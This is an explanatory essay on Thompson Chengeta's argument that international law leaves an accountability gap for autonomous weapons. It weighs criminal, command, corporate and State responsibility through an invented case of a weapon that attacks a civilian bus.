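# Thompson Chengeta on the accountability gap for autonomous weapons in international law

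## The article and the question it asks

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued since the early 2010s about whether international law can deal with such weapons, and much of the argument concerns who is accountable when one kills people the law protects. A machine cannot stand trial, so there is what lawyers call an accountability gap if it does unlawful harm and existing law does not hold any person or institution responsible.

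In *Accountability Gap* (2016), an article in the Denver Journal of International Law and Policy, the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta examines whether any of four existing forms of legal responsibility (individual, command, corporate and State) can cover harm caused by autonomous weapons. Lawyers were still discussing the question in March 2026, when the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, began a series of posts on it with *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*.

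Chengeta has a master's degree from Harvard and a doctorate from the University of Pretoria, and is now a professor at Liverpool John Moores University. According to his biography at the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa, he has also given legal advice to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and several African States, so he has taken part in the debate he writes about.

Chengeta's Pretoria thesis, *The challenges of increased autonomy in weapon systems* (2015), had already examined the same four forms of responsibility. The accountability gap was one of several objections he raised there. He also argued that machines incapable of human judgment would in most cases break the rules that protect civilians, and that letting a machine determine who dies is inconsistent with human dignity. Closing the gap would therefore not have made the weapons acceptable to him.

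### How the question reached the United Nations

Chengeta's doctoral supervisor, Christof Heyns, did more than anyone to bring the subject to governments' attention. In 2013, Heyns was the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that year, he called on States to suspend work on "lethal autonomous robotics" while they decided how to respond. The report's first footnote thanks Chengeta, among others, for help in writing it.

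Part of the case for a pause was the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many people involved. Heyns listed programmers, builders and sellers of hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders as candidates for responsibility, and saw problems with several of them. A commander may not understand the programming well enough to deserve criminal liability, and no one person at a manufacturer is likely to understand how all the components interact. Victims would often have to sue from another country and without the money to do so. Heyns reasoned that if every candidate proved inappropriate or impractical, the users of these weapons would have impunity, and that a weapon whose nature makes responsibility impossible should be considered unlawful for that reason alone.

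Heyns did not say that this point had been reached. His report suggested several solutions: assigning responsibility before the weapon is used, fitting recording devices and reviewing the footage after every lethal use, amending the rules on command responsibility, relying more on State responsibility, and "splitting" responsibility among the candidates. Chengeta's thesis is partly a reply to this list. Two years later, he rejected split responsibility and an adapted form of command responsibility as "faulty and unworkable".

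States discussed the report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, their first debate on such weapons in an international forum, according to the advocacy group Article 36 in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. The discussion then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its member States held a first meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014. Heyns and 17 other experts addressed the meeting and Chengeta attended, according to the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* (2014). Further expert meetings followed in 2015 and 2016.

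Human Rights Watch timed its 38-page study *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, for the second of these meetings. *Mind the Gap* concludes that a gap would exist and that States should close it by banning the weapons. It argues that operators and commanders would escape conviction in most cases and that lawsuits against the military or the manufacturer would usually fail. The claim that there is a gap was therefore familiar by the time Chengeta's article appeared. But *Mind the Gap* has chapters only on criminal and civil accountability, and none on the responsibility of States under international law, which is one of Chengeta's four forms.

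### Which weapons are at issue

The definition of an AWS matters because it determines whether the term covers weapons already in service. The most commonly cited definition, from a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input after activation. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, a critical review of the literature, observes that such general definitions include existing weapons such as the Phalanx, a gun that fires automatically at incoming munitions. Human Rights Watch defined "fully autonomous weapons" as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. By that definition, the Phalanx was only a precursor, and no fully autonomous weapon yet existed in 2015.

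Meaningful human control is the degree of human control over selecting and attacking targets that many States and scholars think the law should require. Some think a person must approve each action, while others think a power of veto is enough. Chengeta had written his Harvard thesis on the elements that define such control, as E-International Relations' *Author profile* notes, and the idea affects how he uses the term "AWS". In the Pretoria thesis he first defines AWS broadly, as robotic weapons that, once activated, can decide when to release force and against whom. He then limits the term to those without meaningful human control, unless he specifies otherwise. Chengeta (2017) similarly uses the abbreviation for "fully" autonomous systems in *Are Autonomous Weapon Systems the Subject of Article 36*, an article on the legal review of new weapons.

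A weapon can still belong to this class if a human supervises it. Heyns had pointed out that robots often make decisions in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor may be unable to see, so the supervisor's power to override them can be useless in practice.

The narrow definition makes the argument easier to win. These weapons are by definition ones that no human meaningfully controls, so it is unsurprising that no human had the control that criminal responsibility usually requires. The argument still has substance, because a State could build such a weapon, and a State or a company may be liable for things it did not control from moment to moment. But a conclusion about these weapons does not apply to a Phalanx. McDougall thinks many participants in the debate are talking past each other because they have different machines in mind.

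In the thesis, Chengeta went further and doubted whether a fully autonomous system is strictly a weapon, warning governments to be wary of accepting "robot combatants". The classification matters for liability. Liability for an unlawful shooting with a rifle falls on the person who fired it, while liability for a soldier's crime falls on the soldier and may extend to the commander. An AWS selects its target as a soldier does, but like a rifle it cannot be punished.

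### One attack, three versions

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, and its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians outweighs the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

Breaking these rules is not always a crime. Human Rights Watch (2010) defines a war crime as a serious violation of IHL that an individual commits with criminal intent, meaning intentionally or recklessly. The mental element required for a crime, called mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), varies by court. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, and McDougall concludes that recklessness is not enough there for the war crimes most relevant to AWS.

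An invented case shows what hangs on this. During a war, an operator releases an AWS over a town. Its software classifies a civilian bus as a troop carrier, the weapon attacks, and twelve people die. No human being approves the strike or has time to stop it. The case comes in three versions:

- A deliberate killing. The operator wanted civilians dead, and released the weapon over the town in the knowledge that it would treat their bus as a military target.
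- A known risk. The operator was after enemy troops but knew that the weapon was likely to misidentify civilian vehicles in a town, and released it anyway.
- An unforeseeable error. The weapon had passed its tests and its legal review, the operator took the precautions that the law requires, and the software failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

In every case the weapon does the same thing and kills civilians, but the people behind it differ in what they wanted and what they knew. McDougall works through comparable situations and thinks it possible, at least in theory, to identify a responsible human in the first two. The hard disagreement is over the unforeseeable error.

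Chengeta's four forms of responsibility apply to different people and bodies behind the attack on the bus. Individual responsibility applies to a person, such as the operator or a programmer, who commits or takes part in a crime with the required mens rea. Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under the superior's effective control. Corporate responsibility would fall on the company that made or programmed the weapon. State responsibility is a State's duty to answer and make reparation for a breach of international law attributable to it. It does not require proof that anyone intended the breach.

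Other writers use "accountability gap" more narrowly. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, applies the term only to criminal law, where courts would struggle to attribute a war crime to anyone if the people involved had little or no control over the weapon. McDougall likewise reserves "accountability" for individual criminal responsibility. The choice of meaning can decide whether a gap exists. After the unforeseeable error there may be nobody to convict, which is a gap in the narrow sense, but the State that used the weapon might still owe reparation for the twelve deaths and so be accountable in the broader sense.

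### What the victims stand to lose

Chengeta is concerned about the gap chiefly because of its effect on victims. International human rights law gives them a right to a remedy. According to Human Rights Watch, this right requires States, among other things, to investigate and prosecute gross violations and to enforce the judgments that victims win in civil suits. Chengeta argued in the thesis that AWS undermine this right because there may be no one to hold responsible for particular violations. McDougall cites the 2016 article for the same concern and quotes its statement that accountability is "the crux of International Law", without which one may as well forget about that law.

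The families of the people on the bus may find that every possible defendant has a plausible excuse. The operator relied on a weapon that had passed its review. The programmer finished work years earlier and had never heard of the town. The commander had no warning that anything was wrong, and the company built what the military ordered. These excuses could all be honest, and together they would leave the families with nobody to claim against.

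Chengeta grants in the thesis that AWS have advantages. They can take over dull, dirty and dangerous work from soldiers, and because they do not tire or act out of anger, malice or frustration, they could also save civilian lives. Two further advantages bear directly on accountability. First, an AWS can keep a digital trail, which can help bring perpetrators to justice. A log of the attack on the bus might show what the sensors had registered and which instructions the operator had entered, and so help investigators tell a deliberate killing from an error, though it could not prove a guilty mind if nobody had one. Second, an AWS will not wilfully commit crimes, as a soldier might. But this also means that when the weapon does kill unlawfully, there is no perpetrator where the law would normally look for one.

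Heyns and Human Rights Watch put more weight on deterrence. They argue that people who expect punishment take more care, which makes civilians safer. This reasoning is strong for deliberate killings and known risks. It is much weaker for unforeseeable errors, because the threat of punishment cannot make anyone avoid a mistake that nobody could foresee, except perhaps by discouraging armies from using unpredictable weapons. The victim's claim to a remedy does not weaken in the same way, because the loss is just as great when the error was unforeseeable.

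Some lawyers think the accountability gap does not need fixing. McDougall reports that they compare deaths caused by autonomous weapons to those caused by a conventional weapon that malfunctions, or by a tired or frightened soldier who kills a civilian by mistake. Those deaths cannot be prosecuted as war crimes either. McDougall also finds circular the argument in *Mind the Gap* that a gap would defeat States' duty to prosecute war crimes. The Geneva Conventions oblige States to prosecute wilful killing, but if nobody had the required mens rea, there was no wilful killing to prosecute.

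This objection is weaker against an argument from the right to a remedy. A remedy is owed for a violation whether or not the violation was also a crime, so the deaths on the bus could call for investigation and redress even if no court could convict anyone. But this also makes it harder for Chengeta to establish a gap in his wide sense. If victims can have a remedy even when nobody committed a crime, a company or a State might be able to provide it, so he has to show that those routes fail as well as the criminal ones.

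## Can an operator, programmer or commander be held criminally responsible?

To convict someone of a war crime over the attack on the bus, a prosecutor must prove an act, a causal link between the act and the deaths, and mens rea. Most of the dispute about AWS is over mens rea. McDougall examines it for two kinds of war crime in the Rome Statute. The first is attacking civilians, which requires that the perpetrator intended civilians to be the object of the attack. The second is killing a protected person, which requires that the perpetrator knew the facts that gave the victim protection. The Statute calls this second crime wilful killing in wars between States and murder in other armed conflicts.

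Article 30 of the Statute sets the general rule on intent and knowledge. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". That awareness also counts as knowledge. In its judgment on the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, the International Criminal Court (ICC) took the quoted phrase to require "virtual certainty".

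Neither recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) nor negligence (failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed) meets that standard. But the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda accepted recklessness, so another court might convict an operator whom the ICC would acquit.

### The operator

The operator is clearly criminally responsible for the deliberate killing, because they had both intent and knowledge. It makes no legal difference that software chose the moment of attack. Heller (2023) writes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that even most critics of AWS accept this.

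An operator who knew the risk is harder to convict than it may seem. McDougall sees "a good chance" of convicting an operator of wilful killing or murder for sending a weapon into an area full of civilians while knowing that it could not reliably recognise them. Yet the Katanga test requires the operator to have been virtually certain that protected people would die, and this operator knew only that mistakes were likely. A prosecutor could answer that the chance of a mistake grows with each encounter. If a weapon misidentifies one civilian vehicle in ten and encounters fifty, the chance of at least one mistake is above 99 per cent, assuming that the errors are independent. No court has had to decide whether this statistical certainty is enough for an AWS. The prosecutor would not need the argument before a court that accepts recklessness.

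After the unforeseeable error, the operator had neither intent nor knowledge, and could also plead mistake of fact, which is a defence under the Statute if it negates the mental element. A lower standard would not obviously help the prosecutor, because the operator behaved as a reasonable person would. Crootof (2016) reaches the same result with larger examples in *War Torts*, which argues that an AWS might sink a cruise ship or bring down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody would then be criminally liable under existing international law.

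Chengeta's case for an accountability gap is strongest here, because operators without meaningful control over a weapon are unlikely to know what a particular attack will hit.

The act and the causal link may also be in doubt. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, discusses both in her reply to Heller, *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta's view that it is unclear whether an attack resulting from a system's failure counts as the user's act. Causation often depends on what the defendant could foresee, and with some AI methods nobody may be able to reconstruct why the system acted as it did.

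Some lawyers deny that an autonomous weapon can make an unforeseeable error without human fault. Charles Dunlap argues that deploying a weapon while expecting it to attack unforeseeably is itself a punishable breach. Tim McFarland argues that an attack is illegal if nobody can take enough precautions to ensure that the weapon strikes only lawful targets, and that anyone who does take them is exercising control. In the book chapter *Accountability* (2020), he therefore rejects the idea that autonomy creates an accountability gap.

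McDougall doubts that the dilemma is so clear-cut. The law does not require perfection from human soldiers, and she thinks it would not require a 100 per cent success rate from a machine. Testing also cannot be exhaustive. She gives the example of a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, which avoided the task in ways nobody had anticipated. An AWS could similarly pass every reasonable test and still do something unexpected.

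A second weakness in Dunlap and McFarland's argument is that failing to take precautions may not be a crime. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, points out that international law does not criminalise a breach of the duty to take precautions in attack, though the State can be held responsible for it. Showing that somebody broke the law is therefore not enough to close a gap in criminal responsibility.

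### The programmer

Existing law could easily cover a programmer who secretly coded the weapon to attack civilians. McDougall explains that a court could treat the programmer as the perpetrator, acting through an operator who knew nothing of the plan, or as a co-perpetrator if the two had a common plan.

The programmer in the bus case did neither. If the operator committed the crime, the remaining possibility is to prosecute the programmer for assisting it, and McFarland and his co-author Tim McCormack found three obstacles to this, which McDougall summarises:

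- A war crime must have a connection with an armed conflict, and programmers usually finish their work before the conflict begins.
- Courts have not clearly accepted that someone can aid a crime before the crime takes place.
- The programmer must have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A programmer who knew about a flaw and kept quiet to meet a deadline had no such purpose.

McFarland and McCormack suggest that States could amend the first and last of these requirements. McDougall replies that liability for assistance would still require somebody else to have committed the crime. If the error was unforeseeable, nobody has committed a crime that the programmer could have assisted.

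The case is different if an official later learns that an error in the code makes the weapon attack indiscriminately, but keeps it in service. McDougall thinks that official probably has the mens rea for both crimes. Responsibility would then fall on the official rather than the person who made the error.

Critics of AWS also argue that so many people contribute to an AWS that it may be difficult to tell which of them is responsible (the problem of "many hands"). This difficulty of proof could defeat a prosecution for a deliberate killing if investigators cannot establish who entered the instructions, though the weapon's digital trail may help them.

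### The commander of a human operator

Military tribunals developed command responsibility largely after the Second World War, in cases such as that of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if:

- the people who committed the crimes were subordinates under the commander's effective control;
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes;
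- the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities.

The Statute also requires the crimes to be a result of the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

Command responsibility applies as usual when the subordinate is a human being who uses an AWS. If the operator set out to kill the people on the bus and the commander knew but did nothing, the commander is liable just as if the operator had used a rifle. Chengeta does not dispute this. Spadaro cites the 2016 article to support the point that superiors remain responsible for crimes that a court can ascribe to developers, programmers and operators.

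But the commander's liability depends on the operator's crime. Spadaro concludes that if the weapon's autonomy kept the operator from forming the necessary mens rea, as with an unforeseeable error, the operator's superior is not responsible either.

This protection may end after a first malfunction because, Spadaro argues, the operator and commander are then "on notice". If they keep using the weapon and it destroys a second bus, the commander may be liable for failing to prevent a crime, and might have been required to withdraw the weapon until engineers had corrected it. The operator would still be liable only with the mens rea for the second attack, which again raises the problem of virtual certainty. Even so, the gap is narrower than it first seems, because an error becomes foreseeable once people learn of it.

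### The weapon as a subordinate

A bolder proposal treats the weapon itself as the subordinate, so the commander would be responsible for the machine's attack on the bus even if the operator was innocent. Chengeta called this adaptation unworkable in his thesis. Spadaro cites Chengeta's 2016 article for the view that people who develop, program or operate an AWS are not superiors with effective control over a subordinate.

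In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) make a detailed case for the proposal. They write about malicious software, such as the Stuxnet worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, but most of their reasoning would apply equally to an armed drone. They turn to command responsibility because they accept that direct responsibility fails where a weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a complex environment.

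Buchan and Tsagourias start from the point that weapons and soldiers both work within an organised system of command. They find that most of the ICC's listed signs of effective control fit autonomous weapons. A commander can give an autonomous weapon orders, monitor it, restrict its area of operation and withdraw it. Spadaro replies that commanders can replace or withdraw any weapon, including missiles, which nobody considers subordinates. Other signs on the list, such as powers of promotion and discipline, make sense only for people. Soldiers also bring common sense and a basic morality to their training, and the threat of punishment can deter them. Spadaro's argument is stronger here, because the similarities that Buchan and Tsagourias describe do not distinguish an autonomous weapon from ordinary equipment.

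The knowledge requirement is easier to apply to autonomous weapons. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders could not plead ignorance of technology, because the "should have known" standard requires them to learn what their weapons can do and to question the information they receive. A commander who ignored reports of defective software would not meet it. But the standard is reasonableness, so a commander who made a reasonable assessment that turned out to be wrong would not be liable.

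A commander can also prevent a machine from doing harm by testing it, restricting it or switching it off, but punishing it is difficult. Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the ICC's broad definition of "repress", which includes restraining and holding back, and say that a commander could meet the duty to repress by having the defect repaired or removing the weapon from the field. Spadaro objects that the commander could never discipline a machine or hand it over for prosecution, and concludes that there can be no effective control. That conclusion seems too strong. The ICC defines effective control as the material ability to prevent crimes, repress them *or* submit them to the authorities, so a commander who lacks one of these powers may still have control.

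The most serious obstacle is that command responsibility requires a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around this. The first is to argue that an AWS can have mens rea because it can register a circumstance and predict the consequences of an attack. This stretches the concept a long way, since mens rea identifies who deserves blame, and Buchan and Tsagourias accept that the machine is not a moral agent.

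Their second, preferred approach is to treat the wrongful act alone as enough. They compare the weapon to a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier may escape conviction, but a commander who failed to prevent the killing does not. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine is never capable of mens rea, and finds no convincing reason to drop the requirement of a complete crime.

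This disagreement stems from an older one about what commanders are guilty of. Article 28 makes them responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes, and Spadaro reports that most scholars and judges understand the doctrine that way. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the approach of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which treated the offence as the commander's own neglect of duty. If neglect is the offence, it matters less whether a machine can have a criminal state of mind. But even that tribunal held commanders responsible because of "crimes committed" by subordinates, so its approach does not clearly remove the need for a crime.

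Even if Buchan and Tsagourias are right on every point, the adaptation fails in the case where its supporters need it most, the unforeseeable error. The commander would still escape liability, because no reasonable commander would have known that the bus was in danger. Buchan and Tsagourias also accept that a weapon pursuing its own goals would be outside the commander's effective control, and that the doctrine faces serious difficulties as autonomy increases.

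It would make a difference in a case that the three versions of the bus attack leave out, where a commander could have discovered the flaw but never read the test reports. This is negligence, which Article 30 does not cover. McDougall suggests that if there is evidence of real wrongdoing, a court could probably convict the commander as a perpetrator without adapting the doctrine. That is true of a commander who knew about the flaw, but not of one who was merely careless. The objection to convicting the careless commander is that it would be unfair. Spadaro thinks a negligence standard for whoever is supposedly in control of a machine would conflict with the principle of no punishment without fault.

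Other scholars propose new laws. McDougall reviews proposals to punish officials for foreseeable failures in reviewing an AWS they procure, or commanders for gross carelessness in authorising its deployment. Neither proposal would cover a case in which everyone took proper care. Hin-Yan Liu's would, by making it a crime to introduce such weapons onto the battlefield, whatever the accused knew. But McDougall observes that this amounts to a ban on AWS.

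### Human mistakes that also go unpunished

Criminal law therefore has a gap, at least for unforeseeable errors. McDougall thinks that people who use this gap as an argument against AWS are reasoning in the wrong order. Every crime in the Rome Statute that concerns a particular weapon rests on an earlier ban in IHL, so States should decide whether to prohibit a weapon before they ask whom to punish for using it. She adds that if having no one to convict for unlawful civilian deaths were enough to justify a ban, it would also justify banning human soldiers.

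Heller, who advises the ICC Prosecutor on war crimes, argues that an accountability gap counts against AWS only if it is larger than the gap that exists when States use human soldiers. Soldiers already go unpunished for honest mistakes, which are common. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He expects AWS eventually to recognise targets better than people do, in which case fewer deaths from misidentification would go unpunished.

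The result of the test depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose that human troops unlawfully kill 100 civilians, 40 deliberately and 60 by honest mistake, and that AWS in the same campaign would kill 30, all through unforeseeable errors. Using AWS would reduce the number of deaths for which nobody can be guilty from 60 to 30, but raise their share of all deaths from 60 to 100 per cent. Heller's reasoning supports measuring the gap by number, and it is hard to see why anyone concerned with protecting civilians should prefer to measure it by share. The comparison is also a problem for Chengeta's argument from the right to a remedy, because the families of the 60 people killed by human mistake could not have seen anyone convicted either.

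Bo concedes that a gap already exists but argues that it should not be accepted as inevitable. She thinks the word "mistake" can hide failures throughout a targeting process, in which the analyst blames the commander's demands, the commander blames the intelligence, and nobody feels responsible. She also thinks Heller compares the wrong things, because armies mostly combine people with AI, which makes it difficult to say whose error a wrong strike was. She cites a +972 Magazine report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets, in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. There are also no good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's.

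Heller replied in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He cites psychological research on decisions under stress and records of how accurately soldiers shoot, and argues that whether AI improves or impairs human decisions is an empirical question. He also argues that a State that wants to use an autonomous weapon must prove that the weapon would comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers would in the situation at hand. This is a good defence of comparing AWS with soldiers, but it also means that nobody can assume AWS will meet that standard while the evidence is poor. Heller does not address Bo's points about criminal responsibility, and her objection that existing impunity is a poor standard for comparison still stands.

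Bo proposes rethinking the elements of war crimes. She expects prosecutors to rely more on failures to supervise and on what the accused could have foreseen about the risk of harm. She also warns against blaming people just because they were nearest, as has happened to pilots after accidents involving automated aircraft. Rethinking the elements this way could make it easier to convict an operator who took a known risk or a commander who never read the test reports. It would not help convict anyone for an unforeseeable error, because liability would still depend on what the accused could have foreseen.

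## Can a company or a State answer instead?

Even if no court could convict anyone for the attack on the bus, a company or a State might still have to pay the families of the dead, because neither needs a guilty mind to owe compensation.

### The manufacturer

The ICC cannot try the company that built the weapon, because it has jurisdiction only over natural persons. Stamp (2021), in *Assessments of Liability for Violations of International Law involving Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, quotes the Nuremberg tribunal's statement that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". The judges were rejecting the argument that international law governs States and not individuals, and did not decide whether a company could share the guilt.

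Some national courts can prosecute companies. In 2021 France's Court of Cassation ruled that the cement maker Lafarge could face a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity over payments to armed groups in Syria. It held that an accomplice need only know of the crimes, which is easier to prove than the purpose the Rome Statute requires. A company that sold an AWS knowing that the buyer meant to attack civilians might be convicted under such a test. It could not be convicted this way after an unforeseeable error, because there would be no crime for it to be complicit in.

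The families could try a civil suit instead, but they would first have to prove that the weapon was defective. A wrong classification does not prove this, because every system that recognises objects makes some errors, and the military may have accepted this weapon's error rate when buying it. Opaque algorithms also make it hard to prove that developers were negligent, as the Lieber Institute's 2026 post points out. Product liability law often does not require proof of negligence, but European Union law generally excuses a producer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which is close to the definition of an unforeseeable error.

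American law gives military suppliers further protection. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A manufacturer that built what the military ordered would often qualify for this protection.

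Victims' families have already sued a government and weapon manufacturers over a highly automated weapon system. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. The ship used the Aegis Combat System, which some writers count as an autonomous weapon system, although here the captain gave the order to fire. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the families' claims against the US government and the companies that had built Aegis, holding that the government's protection from suits over combat activities also covered its suppliers.

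Foreign victims face more obstacles. McDougall lists several identified by other writers, including the difficulty of suing across borders and the small number of countries with suitable laws on product liability or wrongful death. In the United States, foreigners have used the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 to sue companies for complicity in abuses abroad, but the Supreme Court has narrowed this route. It ruled out suits against foreign companies in *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), and held in *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021) that general corporate decisions made in the United States do not connect a claim closely enough to the country. A case against the technology company Cisco, which came before the Court in 2026, raised the question of whether the statute covers aiding and abetting at all. The answer matters to victims of a deliberate killing, but not to victims of an unforeseeable error.

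McDougall cites Chengeta's 2016 article and the Human Rights Watch study among the works that consider the alternatives to criminal responsibility insufficient. This view is persuasive as a description of existing law. But most of the obstacles to holding manufacturers liable also protect the makers of ordinary missiles, and legislatures could remove those obstacles, for example by requiring manufacturers to insure against misidentification.

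The case for holding a company responsible is stronger for autonomous weapons than for missiles, because developers' decisions help determine what an autonomous weapon attacks. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 study by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), makes this point about developers' decisions but leaves corporate responsibility for others to examine.

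### What makes a State responsible

A State is easier to identify than a negligent programmer and usually has more money than a manufacturer. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on when a State is responsible in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Lawyers widely regard the Articles as reflecting customary law, which binds all States, although the Articles are not a treaty.

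A State commits an internationally wrongful act when two conditions are met:

- the conduct is attributable to the State;
- the conduct breaches one of the State's international obligations.

The State must then end any continuing wrongful conduct and make full reparation for the injury. The Articles do not require intent or negligence, but the obligation breached might.

Conduct is easy to attribute to a State if its soldiers used the weapon. Armed forces are an organ of the State, which is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Some scholars have argued that a State is not responsible for what a fully autonomous machine does if the State lacks direct and effective control over it. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the relevant conduct is the commander's decision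 to use the weapon. She notes that even Human Rights Watch accepted that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the State that used the weapon.

The conduct of a programmer at a private company is harder to attribute to a State. Bo and colleagues explain that the State is responsible for it only if the programmer acted on the State's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the State adopts the conduct as its own. Otherwise the State is responsible only for its own failures, such as not reviewing the weapon properly.

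### Can a State break the law by accident?

Breach is the harder condition to meet. McDougall sees no convincing argument that AWS raise unique problems for State responsibility, because it does not depend on proof of intent. The Articles do not require such proof, but the IHL rule of distinction may contain its own mental element. The rule forbids making civilians the object of an attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a soldier who attacks civilians by honest mistake has broken it.

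Pacholska reports that some scholars consider the rule objective, because the treaties mention wilfulness only when they define the corresponding war crime. Others say that directing an attack at someone implies intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake can negate.

Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in the few relevant decisions. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but did not find Eritrea responsible because there was no evidence that it had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London described the rule as a prohibition of "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also interpreted the rule as requiring intent.

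Pacholska illustrates the problem with an automated gun that guards a military base. Villagers approach the base at night while fleeing an attack. They carry machetes for protection and ignore warnings to stop. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska thinks the State has not broken the law in this version if no other precaution was feasible. In the other version, a fully autonomous gun fires without confirmation. She considers this a breach, because the commander did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

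The unforeseeable version of the bus case is difficult to classify. Nobody confirmed the target, which suggests a breach on Pacholska's reasoning, but the operator took the precautions the law requires. If tests had shown that the weapon recognised vehicles as reliably as a sentry does, it is hard to see why the law would have required a sentry's confirmation as well. The families would then have to argue that a State can violate the rule of distinction by accident.

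Other rules would not help the families much. Proportionality depends on the harm that the attacker expected, and nobody expected the weapon to hit a bus. Bo and colleagues report that a reckless attack could violate the separate ban on indiscriminate attacks, but this operator was not reckless. Pacholska adds that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, which excuses the State because the event was beyond its control. A design flaw that the reviewers overlooked could put the State in breach of its duty to review new weapons, but the families would struggle to prove this because States need not publish their reviews.

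Governments disagree about accidents too. The United States told the CCW meetings that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland said that States remain responsible for "unlawful acts and resulting harm" caused by their autonomous weapons, including when the weapons malfunction or produce unexpected outcomes. The Swiss position is better for the families, but it refers to unlawful acts and does not quite settle whether an accident is one.

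Pacholska accepts that a responsibility gap may exist, but attributes it to IHL rather than AI, because a sentry's honest mistake has the same legal result as a machine's. This is a good answer to anyone who blames the gap on autonomy, but it does not help the victims. The gap could also matter more if armies replace soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians deliberately, with machines that do so only by mistake.

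Pacholska also worries that a commander could face discipline or prosecution for deploying a fully autonomous weapon, even if the weapon had passed its review and had been used as tested. This is because existing law holds the State responsible for the weapon on the basis that the commander was wrong to deploy it. She suggests that States instead treat such weapons as their agents and accept responsibility for the weapons' conduct directly, an approach no State or court has tried.

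The suggestion would spare the commander, but it addresses attribution, which was already the easier condition to meet. If the rule of distinction requires intent, a machine that cannot intend anything would not violate it either, so States would also have to agree that the rule can be broken without intent, at least for these weapons.

### Why the families may still get nothing

Suppose the attack on the bus did break the law. The Articles allow an injured State to demand reparation, and other States to invoke responsibility when the obligation protects a collective interest, but the Articles do not give the families a court in which to sue. If the victims were foreigners, the families depend on the victims' own government to take up the claim. If the victims were citizens of the State that attacked them, as they might be in a civil war, the families depend on other governments that were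 not themselves injured.

A suit in another country's courts would probably fail because of State immunity, the rule that one State's courts do not judge the sovereign acts of another. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing civil claims over Nazi war crimes. The families could sue in the courts of the State that used the weapon, but those courts may refuse to hear claims about combat, as the American court did after the *Vincennes* attack.

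Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal responsibility. A claim between States can therefore succeed where a private suit has failed, but only if a government is willing and able to pursue it, and the victims do not control the outcome.

This supports Chengeta's concern about the right to a remedy. McDougall gives two further reasons why writers consider alternatives to criminal responsibility insufficient. One is that only criminal law provides deterrence and retribution. The other is that a killing that would be prosecuted if committed with another weapon should not be treated differently because the weapon was autonomous. Even McFarland, who denies that there is a gap, concludes in *Accountability* that State responsibility is unlikely to be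 enough to restrain violations.

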